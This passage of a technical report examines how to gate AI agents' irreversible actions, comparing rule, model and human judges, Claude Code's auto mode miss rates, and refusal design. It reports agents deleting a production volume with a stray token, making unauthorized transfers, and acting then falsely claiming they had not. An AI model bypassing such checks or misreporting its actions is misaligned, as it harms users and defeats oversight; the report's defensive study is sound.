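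None of this applies to actions the agent can take by bypassing the enforcement point, as the PocketOS agent could with its stray token. Saha states that AADP can't detect such a bypass and recommends checking that none exists.

A firm can look for these routes by listing every credential the agent's software can read, including those in old files and settings. It can remove any that work directly on the bank or database, then try a harmless version of the action from the agent's own environment without a permit, such as deleting an empty test volume. If the deletion succeeds, the agent could delete a real volume the same way. The firm should repeat the test whenever it gives the agent a new tool or credential, since either could open another route.

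## Who should judge the record: a rule, a model or a person?

Requiring a permit does little good if the decision point approves every record it receives. The judge could be a set of fixed rules, a second language model or a person. Letting the agent decide for itself when not to act would take fewer resources, so how well agents do that matters.

### Agents judging their own actions

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ by one change to the user's instruction, the data or the available tools. The agent should do the task in one version, but in the other the change gives it a reason to refuse or ask a question, such as a missing detail or two documents that contradict each other. A model scores on a pair only if it gets both versions right, so a model that always acts or always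 refuses scores zero. Software checked the log for actions the agent shouldn't have taken, and another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether the agent's final message amounted to a refusal or a question.

Gemini 3.1 Pro got 59.5% of the pairs right, Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%, and GPT-4o came last with 33.0%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but correctly held back on only 59.1% of the others. They were no better at holding back when a task would change something than when it only required a report.

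Each model tried each task only once, and newer models have come out since. But more capable models won't necessarily be better at abstaining, because skill at completing tasks had little to do with skill at abstaining. Between generations, the Claude and Gemini models got better at abstaining, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got worse.

Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where it should have held back, the agent acted and then claimed that it hadn't.

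Three models (GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) tried to transfer $5,000,000, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. A test that counted only completed transfers would have wrongly recorded three safe outcomes, but Liu and colleagues check whether the model made the transfer call. A low balance also doesn't prevent smaller mistakes. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorized $500 transfers after acknowledging that the verification tool was missing.

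### Rules

A rule gives the same result for the same record every time, and anyone can read it in advance. A planted email can't create an exception to it. A firm needs only a rule to reject a payment over the limit or an expired approval.

But a rule can use only the facts it receives. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove temporary build files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes the command "make clean && make", whose effect depends on a file in the project. In one project, the command deletes only the temporary files, while in another it also deletes the source code and its history. A rule that receives only the command can't distinguish these cases.

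People also write careless rules to avoid being interrupted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, by June, about half of the active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything.

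### Models

A model can judge whether an action fits what the user asked for, which is hard to put into a rule. Claude Code's auto mode uses a model this way. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 in *Auto mode for Claude Code* and explains its design in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Rules allow read-only tools and edits inside the user's project. A separate model judges most other actions, including shell commands. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If that decision is to block, the model examines the action again and reasons at length before making a final decision.

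The judge sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from persuading the judge to approve an action, and it keeps instructions planted in a web page from reaching the judge. But the judge also can't check what the agent found out. In the PocketOS deletion, it would have seen the volume's identifier but no lookup result showing what the volume held.

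Anthropic measured two kinds of error:

| Test | First look only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls by employees) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look makes auto mode bearable for everyday work, but it more than doubles the share of overreaching actions that get through. The stricter first look may be better for irreversible actions, because these are rare enough for a person to review the false alarms. The 17% figure is rough because it comes from only 52 cases.

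In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For instance, a user wrote "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the judge treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Auto mode has also stopped serious mistakes. Inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes in about 2,000 pods, which are groups of running programs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The judge flagged the commands before they ran because of what they would do, whereas the obstacle in the $5 million case was a low balance.

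Other model judges have also greatly reduced failures in tests, but many remained. In *SAFECOEVO*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) added a small guard model to an agent in 1,024 test episodes, many of them attacks. The share of episodes with an unsafe outcome fell from 74.7% to 28.1%. Their full system, which also learns from feedback after each task, lowered it to 14.0%. For irreversible actions, some of that feedback would come from real losses.

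A model may also fail to give a usable answer. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether guard models respect authorization, and one model with a very short output limit gave invalid answers to 67 of its 160 inputs. The decision point should fail closed in this case too.

### Better evidence for a model judge

Wu, Chen and colleagues argue that model judges often fail because they lack information about what a command will do, and that making them stricter doesn't help. Their system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. A model then reads a short report of what changed and compares it with the user's request. If the model approves, the system keeps the result. Otherwise, the system restores the copy and gives the agent a reason.

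In one test, researchers hid harmful behaviour inside tools that a user had asked an agent to run. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks was paired with a safe one that had the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| What the judge saw besides the conversation | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| A model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
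| The observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The prediction prevented slightly more harm, but the judge could tell dangerous commands from safe ones only when it was given the observed effects. Good evidence doesn't make up for a poor judge, since a weaker model given the same report still allowed harm in 33.3% of the dangerous tasks.

They also ran auto mode on these tasks, and 62.7% ended in harm. The judge in that test was another company's model, so the figure doesn't describe the product as Anthropic ships it. When they replaced auto mode's judge with Caper inside Claude Code, harm fell to 6.9%.

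Caper handles shell commands whose effects stay inside the copy. For a bank transfer, the judge has to rely more on looked-up facts, such as whether the account number matches the supplier's earlier invoices.

### People

Unlike a rule or a model, a person can take responsibility for a decision and can phone the supplier if something looks odd. But users accept nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode puts the share at 93%, and its August 2026 post puts it at 97%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. However, the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

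Anthropic also reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

| Who blocked the dangerous command | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and auto mode | 137 |
| Auto mode only | 800 |
| The tester only | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The testers therefore caught 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, although the people who got through 50 prompts may have been faster or less careful from the start.

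A tired reviewer seems to add little to a model judge, since the testers caught only six commands that auto mode allowed. But the testers weren't risking a real project and may have paid less attention than an engineer working on a live database. Anthropic was also comparing manual approval with its own product, which was about to become the default instead. An independent experiment with people protecting their own systems would be much more convincing.

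Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they did in each.

Besides fatigue, another difficulty is that permission prompts usually concern details people have left to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used Claude to classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Permission prompts usually concern how, which may be one reason why people question plans more often than commands. For example, an approver may struggle to judge a database command but know at once that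 nobody should delete the customers' bookings.

### The Anthropic autonomy study

Approval fatigue would be much less of a problem if people had to approve only irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, gives some idea of how rare these are. It took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API. Claude then read each call with its surrounding context and classified it:

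- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

For privacy reasons, researchers couldn't inspect the underlying data themselves. In their checks, Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the first two figures as upper bounds. "Involved" also doesn't mean a person approved the call. Claude couldn't always tell real actions from tests. The sample covers only one company's models, and nearly half of the calls were in software engineering.

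If the 0.8% is about right, a person would see eight requests per 1,000 calls instead of one for every call. The share could be far higher for an agent that deals with customers or browses the web. In the replay of recorded attacks, most of the harmless runs would have needed at least one approval.

The study also found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users are moving from approving each step to watching and intervening, and argues that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action.

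That seems reasonable for actions people can undo. But people can interrupt an agent only if they have time, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. The study is a good argument against requiring approval for every action, but it doesn't show that the 0.8% can go without it.

Then in August, Anthropic made automatic approval, called auto mode, the default on several Claude Code plans. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

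### What the law expects of a human overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in hiring and credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations.

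Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd, at least two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act's rules for high-risk systems are among the last to take effect. An agent that pays ordinary supplier invoices probably isn't high-risk, so a firm can't rely on Article 14 to decide when such an agent needs approval.

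An approval that a person clicks through without reading would do little for this kind of oversight. The testers who missed 86% of the dangerous commands could all have refused them.

### A division of labour

Each judge can do the part it is best at, in this order:

1. **Rules reject invalid records.** The decision point refuses a record with a missing field, an expired approval, an amount over the limit or a target that doesn't exist. The agent gets the reason, and nobody has to read the record.
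2. **Software gathers the facts.** It looks up the target and its dependencies, checks the backup and does a dry run if there is one.
3. **A model looks for contradictions.** It compares the action with the user's own words and the gathered facts. It can refuse the action or pass on a warning, but it can't approve anything irreversible.
4. **A person decides.** The approver sees only records that have passed the first three steps.

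Suppose an agent proposes ten irreversible payments in a day. Rules reject three because the invoices are already paid, and the model sends one back because the user asked for a quote, not a purchase. The approver then has six decisions to make and can spend a few minutes on each.

If a rule blocks an action, no model or person who reviews the record afterwards should be able to override it. If a person thinks a spending limit is too low, someone with the authority to change it should raise it, and the agent should then submit a new record. If reviewers could make exceptions, an agent could get around the limit with a persuasive explanation.

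If a standing rule takes the place of individual approval for small routine payments, someone should check a sample of them afterwards.

The system shouldn't start asking less often just because a person keeps saying yes. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns from its user's decisions. For a simulated user who approved 95% of requests, the agent skipped a check on low-risk plans, though warning signs such as security-sensitive files still triggered it. That exception is essential because if a user approves everything out of habit, an agent that adapts to the habit will remove the remaining checks too. Irreversible actions should always need approval.

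### What the reviewer needs on screen

A prompt that shows only a command and two buttons asks the reviewer to work out the consequences. For the PocketOS deletion, it might have shown "volumeDelete" and a long identifier. A more useful screen would have answered these questions:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What will happen? | The platform will delete the production database's volume |
| Who asked for this? | Nobody. The user's request, quoted in full, concerns a staging task |
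| What else will it affect? | The live application, and every backup stored on the volume |
| Can we undo it? | Only to a copy that is three months old |
| What remains unconfirmed? | The agent's claim that only staging uses the volume |
| Is there a safer way? | Delete it through the dashboard, which allows 48 hours to undo |

The screen should show the most alarming facts first, in ordinary language, with the full command and the evidence one click away. It should also let the reviewer ask a question or pass the decision to someone else, because a reviewer who doesn't understand a request may otherwise approve it just to let the work continue.

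Caper offers some evidence on how much to show, though a model read its reports. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw log of what the command did. When Wu and colleagues removed the lines showing the exact changes to file contents, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. A good summary can therefore leave out most of the log, but it has to keep the actual change. For a payment to a new account, that means showing the old and new account numbers side by side.

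A firm can also measure its own reviewers the way Anthropic measured the testers. It could occasionally insert a record with a serious error, make sure approving it has no effect, and count how many reviewers notice. If most of them miss it, the firm needs fewer requests or a clearer screen, and should stop treating those approvals as a safeguard.

### Keeping the proposer and the approver apart

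An agent that has mistaken a production volume for a test volume will make the same mistake when it checks its own record. *Shall We Approve?* tests this with YoloFS, a system that shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets it reverse them. The agent reversed something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. Of the 36 tasks in which it reversed nothing, 33 ended in harm. On a second set of tasks, YoloFS left slightly more harm than no approval at all (21.2% compared with 19.7%). Wu and colleagues attribute this to credentials that nobody could recall once the agent had sent them.

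The approver has to be someone or something other than the agent, and must decide before the action takes effect. A second model is only partly independent if it reads the agent's account of events. When Anthropic let its judge see the agent's messages and tool results, the judge did worse at catching overreaching actions.

Two models from the same family may also miss the same problems. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) lists language models' potential to favour outputs like their own as a weakness of its study, in which Claude models coded the work of other Claude models. For irreversible actions, a judge from a different developer makes sense, though two developers' models could still make the same mistake.

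When an agent delegates a task, its own proposal can also look like a user's approval. The second agent receives the instruction as though a user had written it, so a judge that sees only the second agent's conversation would conclude that a person had authorized the task. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the judge can still see whether the user asked for it. A record should likewise trace each request back to a named person.

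If an employee asks an agent to pay an invoice and then approves the payment herself, she can catch the agent's mistakes but probably not her own. A fraudulent invoice that fooled her once will probably fool her again. For a large payment, a second person should approve the record, using a login that neither the employee nor the agent can access. That person also needs enough time to check the record and the authority to refuse.

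## When should the agent be denied permission?

A reviewer with the authority to refuse needs to know when to use it, and some records shouldn't reach her at all. Published designs contain most of the rules a firm would need, but they can treat the same record differently, and most allow only two or three outcomes. The procedure below combines their rules with a few new ones. It has four outcomes:

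- Refuse: the decision point closes the request, and the agent can try again only with a new record.
- Ask for a better record: the request stays open while the agent supplies what is missing.
- Escalate: a person decides.
- Permit: the decision point issues a permit for this one action.

### The procedure

The decision point works through these questions in order, and the first "no" determines the outcome.

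| Question | If not | Origin of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the stop switch off? | Refuse | Saha |
| 2. Are the agent's credentials valid, and does a policy cover this type of action? | Refuse | *Before the Tool Call* for credentials, Saha for unknown actions |
| 3. Does the record describe one exact action, with an entry in every field? | Ask for a better record | Synthesis |
| 4. Is the action within every fixed limit? | Refuse | Saha |
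| 5. Has someone with authority over the target asked for this action? | Refuse | Adapted from Wu and colleagues (EBL-Core) |
| 6. Does the platform's own data support the record? | Refuse if the target is different; ask for a better record if facts are missing | Wu and colleagues for the checks; the two outcomes are synthesis |
| 7. Has the agent taken any cheap step that would make the action safer? | Ask for a better record | Synthesis |
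| 8. Can the agent undo the action itself, at a small and known cost, with no doubt about its effects? | Escalate | Synthesis, based on several designs |

If every answer is yes, the decision point issues the permit. A standing rule for small routine payments counts as the person's decision in question 8.

In AADP, Saha requires the decision point to check the stop switch before it looks up any policy, so that no policy entry can override the switch. It must also check the limits before it involves a person, because nobody should have to consider an action that already breaks the rules.

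EBL-Core, by Wu and colleagues, runs its checks in a similar order. It first checks the form of the input, then whether the action matches the trusted intent, then the root policy and its evidence, and finally the operational policy and its evidence. But the result is always "allow" or "deny", so an action is denied whether a document is missing or the recipient is prohibited. An agent can often fetch a missing document in seconds, so a request for a better record should be a separate result from denial.

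An agent could keep changing its entries until one passes, so the decision point should limit the number of attempts, perhaps to two, and look up each corrected fact itself. It should also accept "unknown" as an entry at question 3, because an agent that has to write something else will probably guess.

Designs also differ on what happens when two rules apply to the same action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that checks its deny rules, then its allow rules, and sends any action that matches neither to a person. In *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a design for controlling agents in companies, a rule that requires review takes precedence over one that allows the action. Suppose one rule allows payments to listed suppliers and another requires a person to review any payment to a new account number. If a listed supplier appears to have changed its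 account, the first design allows the payment immediately, while the second holds it for review, which is safer for payments.

AADP refuses unknown actions, while VeriWeave sends them to a person for review. VeriWeave's approach lets new kinds of work continue, but the reviewer has no limits or required evidence to check the action against, and the system can't determine whether the action can be undone. For an agent with access to money or live data, it seems better to refuse until someone has written a policy for that type of action.

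### Waiting for a person

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a long technical guide, gives a compact rule for escalation:

escalate if p_success < τ, or the action is irreversible, or cost > B_auto

Here p_success is the estimated chance of success, τ is the lowest acceptable chance, and B_auto is the most the agent may spend alone. Because the conditions are joined by "or", an irreversible action goes to a person no matter how confident the agent is. Joint guidance from several national cyber agencies, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), also keeps human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*.

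B_auto is different from the fixed limits in question 4. A firm might let its agent spend up to €500 without approval and prohibit any agent payment above €20,000. A person can approve a payment of €4,200, but the decision point should refuse one of €25,000 without asking anyone.

The action has to stay suspended while a person decides. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lets the action resume only when a higher authority answers, but that authority may be another agent with more rights. For an irreversible action, the authority should be a person. The request also needs a deadline, and the decision point should refuse permission if no answer arrives by then.

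An agent can also send so many requests that the approver misses the important ones. Saha suggests limiting how often an agent can propose actions that need approval, and letting old requests expire.

In *Faramesh*, as in AADP, the decision point evaluates an action again after a person approves it. The approval only changes the information available to the decision point.

### Grounds that a reviewer may and may not waive

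A reviewer should not ordinarily waive any of these five grounds:

- Someone has engaged the stop switch.
- No policy covers this type of action.
- The action breaches a fixed limit.
- The target has changed since the agent completed the record.
- Nobody with authority over the target has asked for the action.

In each case, the problem is outside what the reviewer can decide. Other people set the stop switch and the limits for the whole firm. If the target has changed, her approval would cover a different action. If authority is missing, the owner has to supply it. Each problem can also be fixed openly, for example by changing the limit or writing a policy, so that the next request is subject to the same rules.

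The approver may weigh three other grounds for denial: no rollback, uncertain effects and high cost. An action can be worth the risk despite these. A firm has to file its tax return even though it can't recall it, and it may reasonably launch an expensive product that could fail. The approver should be able to see these grounds on the screen and give a reason for approving the action despite them.

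Most of the grounds for denial come from AADP and EBL-Core, but this report divides them into the two groups. EBL-Core, for example, doesn't let a reviewer waive evidence that a policy requires. A firm that wants reviewers to have that choice must write its policy to allow it.

### A request to delete a database volume

In this invented example, a retailer uses a hosting platform that deletes volumes immediately. Daniel, an engineer, tells an agent to cut the storage bill. The agent finds a 400 GB database volume with no running service attached and proposes to delete it. The agent's original record is below, followed by its complete record from the next day.

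| Part | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Delete volume 7F3 in production | Delete volume 7F3 in production |
| Permission | Daniel's request to "cut the storage bill"; owner unknown | Amara, the head of finance, owns the data and approved this exact deletion at 10:05; her approval expires at 11:00 |
| Cost | Saves €40 a month; loss if wrong unknown | Saves €35 a month after paying for a copy; rebuilding the data without the copy would cost about €60,000 |
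| Dependencies | None found in 30 days of connection logs | Thirteen months of logs show one user, a tax report that runs every January; it now reads the copy |
| Rollback | Three backups, all on volume 7F3 | A copy made at 08:30 in separate storage that the agent can't alter; a platform engineer can restore it in 40 minutes; kept for seven years |
| Evidence of safety | The agent's statement that the volume is unused | A test restore at 09:10, in which every table matched; the platform confirmed the volume's identity at 10:00 |
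| Conditions to recheck | None | No changes to the volume since 08:30, no connections, the copy still exists, and the approval is still valid |

In the first run, the stop switch is off, the agent's credentials are valid, and a policy covers deletions. Every field has an entry, even if some are "unknown" or "none", and the volume is below the firm's size limit. The decision point refuses at question 5 because Daniel asked for a lower bill, not for this deletion, and nobody knows who owns the data.

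If Daniel had owned the data and asked for the deletion, the decision point would have gone on to check the backups. The platform's data would have shown that the backups were on the same volume as the data, so the deletion could not have been rolled back. Daniel could accept a permanent loss, but copying the volume first costs only €5 a month, so the decision point would require a better record before taking up anyone's time.

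The agent could use a staff registry to find the owner. *A2H* (2026), a protocol for contact between agents and people, has the agent search one before asking for permission to restart a system. In its example, the agent is looking for the owner of a service but searches for someone who is available and knows Kubernetes. That search finds someone who can answer technical questions but may not be entitled to decide. For a deletion, the registry has to list owners as well as skills.

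In the second run, the record passes the first seven questions. The agent can't restore the volume itself, and the logs could have missed a program that runs less than once a year, so the decision point escalates the request. The UT Austin lecture lists deleting data among actions that need either two people or an emergency procedure. Amara has already approved, so the request goes to Jonas, who runs the platform. He reads the record and approves the request at 10:20.

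The decision point then starts again at question 1, finds nothing new and issues the permit. The enforcement point checks the listed conditions as part of the deletion. If a program had written to the volume at 10:15, the copy would be incomplete, and the enforcement point would stop the deletion.

### What a refusal should return

After the first run, the decision point could return only "permission denied". The agent might then give up, repeat the request or look for another way to delete the volume. The PocketOS agent went looking for a token after it ran into a credential problem. A useful refusal gives the agent something safe to do instead:

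- Reason: nobody who owns this volume has asked for its deletion. The backups are on the same volume and would also be lost.
- Observed state: the volume is in production and holds 400 GB. The account that created it is closed. The logs searched cover only 30 days.
- Safer next step: copy the volume to separate storage, test the copy, search older logs and find the owner.

These three parts follow Witchel's lecture, in which the program prepares the next action without carrying it out. The agent still needs permission for that action. For instance, copying customer data to a new place could expose it.

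The reason includes the backups even though the procedure stopped before it reached them. Under EBL-Core, the decision point gives one main reason but may record every fault it finds. Reporting the faults together keeps the agent from fixing the ownership problem and then being refused again over the backups.

In *Never the Number*, Wu (2026) calls refusal handling the weakest part of most systems that answer questions about company data. Wu recommends that such a system state what it can do, for example by offering the nearest question it can answer or passing the user to a person. Wu built such a system for sales staff, but only hypothesizes that the approach extends to agents' actions.

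A refusal can also reveal too much. If the agent learns that payments above €5,000 need approval, it might split a €6,000 payment in two. The limit should therefore apply to the total paid to a supplier over a period. If the decision point detects signs of fraud, it should send the details to a person and give the agent only a general reason.

### Safer versions of the action

Often the agent can achieve most of what the user wants without an irreversible step.

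One option is to delay deletion. Abdelwahab describes a background process at Railway that schedules a volume for deletion and works out when to delete it. The delay has to apply to every way of deleting a volume, including the API. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another Railway customer lost a volume, and a Railway employee's reply in *Postgress volume lost* attributed the loss to the API's lack of a grace period.

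A delay has drawbacks too. The customer in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* couldn't reinstall a service because the old volume still counted towards a resource limit, and was told that customers can't force the deletion. A delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. In the invented case, Amara's team wouldn't have noticed the volume was gone until January, long after 48 hours had passed.

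For messages, the agent can write a draft and let a person send it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades agents' actions by how hard they are to undo. It lists a draft for a person as fully reversible, a message to a customer as hard to reverse and a payment as irreversible. The safeguard works only if the person reads the draft before sending it.

For payments, the agent can send a small amount first. fintechpov's *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive* describes an agent that pays people in the digital currency USDC and sends money to the right address on the wrong blockchain, where the recipient can't reach it. The amount is normal, the address is on the approved list, and a simulation correctly shows that the transfer will go through. A tiny test payment could reveal the problem if the recipient has to confirm, through a separate trusted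 channel, that it arrived. If no confirmation comes, the agent doesn't send the rest.

fintechpov calls this progressive commitment, and warns that a badly designed test is worse than none because it creates false confidence. Invoice fraud shows how. If a fraudster has replaced the supplier's account number, a one-cent payment will arrive, and the fraudster will happily confirm it by email. Someone has to phone the supplier on a number the firm already had. The test must also use the same account, currency and route as the full payment.

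Small payments can also add up to a large loss. fintechpov describes an agent that keeps making tiny payments to an online service for outdated data. No single payment is large enough to trigger a limit. The agent should therefore have to check that the previous purchase was useful before it makes the next one.

### Do refusals stop too much useful work?

A gate that denies every action prevents every mistake but makes the agent useless, so a firm also has to judge a gate by how much harmless work it interrupts.

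The replay of recorded runs by Waghmare and Sufi also included a more relaxed policy, which asked for approval only for high-severity actions:

| Policy | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Successful harmless runs with no request (of 770) | Harmful actions caught (of 29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity actions only | 1,087 | 312 | 9 |
| Session guard | 1,904 | 119 | 29 |

The relaxed policy interrupted much less but missed 20 of the 29 harmful actions. Which policy is better for a firm depends on how much harm it would suffer from missed harmful actions compared with unnecessary interruptions.

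Let q be the chance that an action is wrong. Let P be the cost of permitting a wrong action, which is the net loss in the expected-loss formula, and F the cost of refusing a good one. Permitting costs qP on average and refusing costs (1 − q)F, so if there is nobody to ask, the decision point should refuse when

q > F / (F + P)

Suppose a wrong supplier payment costs €3,000 after recoveries, and refusing a good one costs a €50 late fee. The agent should be denied permission if the probability that the payment is wrong exceeds 50 / 3,050, or about 1.6%. If paying late would lose the firm an important contract, refusing a good payment costs much more and the threshold rises.

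Asking a person is a third choice. If a review costs r and the reviewer misses a share m of wrong payments but approves all the good ones, asking costs r + mqP on average. With a review cost of €5, the cheapest choice depends heavily on the reviewer:

| Share of wrong payments the reviewer catches | Permit without asking | Ask | Refuse without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | q below 0.17% | 0.17% to 90% | above 90% |
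| 13.6% | q below 1.2% | 1.2% to 1.7% | above 1.7% |

The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. They were judging code, not payments, but the figure shows how much inattentive reviewers can miss. If 2% of an agent's payments are wrong, the firm should ask a careful reviewer, but if the reviewer is as inattentive as those testers, refusing would cost less than asking. For irreversible actions, the "permit without asking" column applies only where a standing rule already covers the payment.

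The firm has to estimate q from past errors with the same type of action. It also has to decide how much risk to take, since the formula doesn't determine that. fintechpov points out that such thresholds are product and risk decisions.

Budgeting for agents' mistakes the way firms already budget for fraud may not be enough. Such budgets work when losses are independent, fintechpov argues, but an agent may repeat one error across thousands of payments. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments, and each mistake costs €3,000. If each payment has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the firm loses about €30,000. If there is instead a 1% chance that one bad address file ruins all 1,000 payments, the average loss is the same, but the firm might lose €3 million in an afternoon. The firm should therefore also limit how many payments can rely on a new, unchecked fact.

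### When waiting does the damage

Refusing an action can also cause irreversible harm. Suppose an attacker is copying 2,000 customer records a minute from a retailer's server. An agent proposes to disconnect the server but has to wait 15 minutes for the on-call engineer to respond. By then, the attacker has 30,000 records, and the retailer can't get them back.

The same formula applies, with the costs reversed. If each stolen record costs the firm €10, refusing to disconnect the server during a real attack costs €300,000. Disconnecting it during a false alarm costs perhaps €1,500 in lost sales. The decision point should therefore refuse only if the chance of a false alarm is above 99.5%. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is plausible because someone can reconnect the server after a false alarm.

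A firm shouldn't leave this calculation to an agent in the middle of an attack. It can agree beforehand on what the agent may do in an emergency, for example:

- Permitted actions: disconnect a server or disable an account, but not delete either one.
- Trigger: an alarm from the monitoring system, which the agent can't set off or edit.
- Limits: at most three servers, and none from a list of servers that other systems need, such as the only DNS server.
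- Duration: the authority ends after 30 minutes unless a person renews it.
- Notice: the system alerts the security team as soon as the agent acts.

The agent still completes a record, though software can fill in most of it. The emergency agreement replaces the individual approval in question 8. It doesn't let the agent change the target or use an action that no policy covers. It also can't override the stop switch, because the security team may have engaged the switch after suspecting that the attacker controls the agent. When the switch is engaged, people have to disconnect the server themselves, so they need a way to do it that doesn't depend on the agent or the decision point.

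An attacker might also fake an emergency to make the agent shut down the firm's own systems, which is another reason to keep the permitted actions few and reversible.

Some emergencies require an irreversible action, such as replacing a root key, which protects many other keys. A person should take that action, not the agent. The usual arrangement is emergency access that engineers call "break-glass", after the glass over a fire alarm. The UT Austin lecture allows it instead of approval by two people, but requires a stronger identity check, fuller logging and a review afterwards. One senior engineer could then replace the key at 3 a.m. without waking a colleague.

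The lecture doesn't specify how the review should work. A sensible review would take place within a day or two, led by someone who didn't use the emergency access. That person would compare the logs with the state of the systems and check whether the emergency was real, whether each action stayed within the agreement, and whether a reversible step would have been enough. If the same emergency recurs, the firm should write an ordinary policy for it. If nobody carries out the review, the emergency authority should lapse until someone does, because otherwise staff will use it to avoid the normal procedure.
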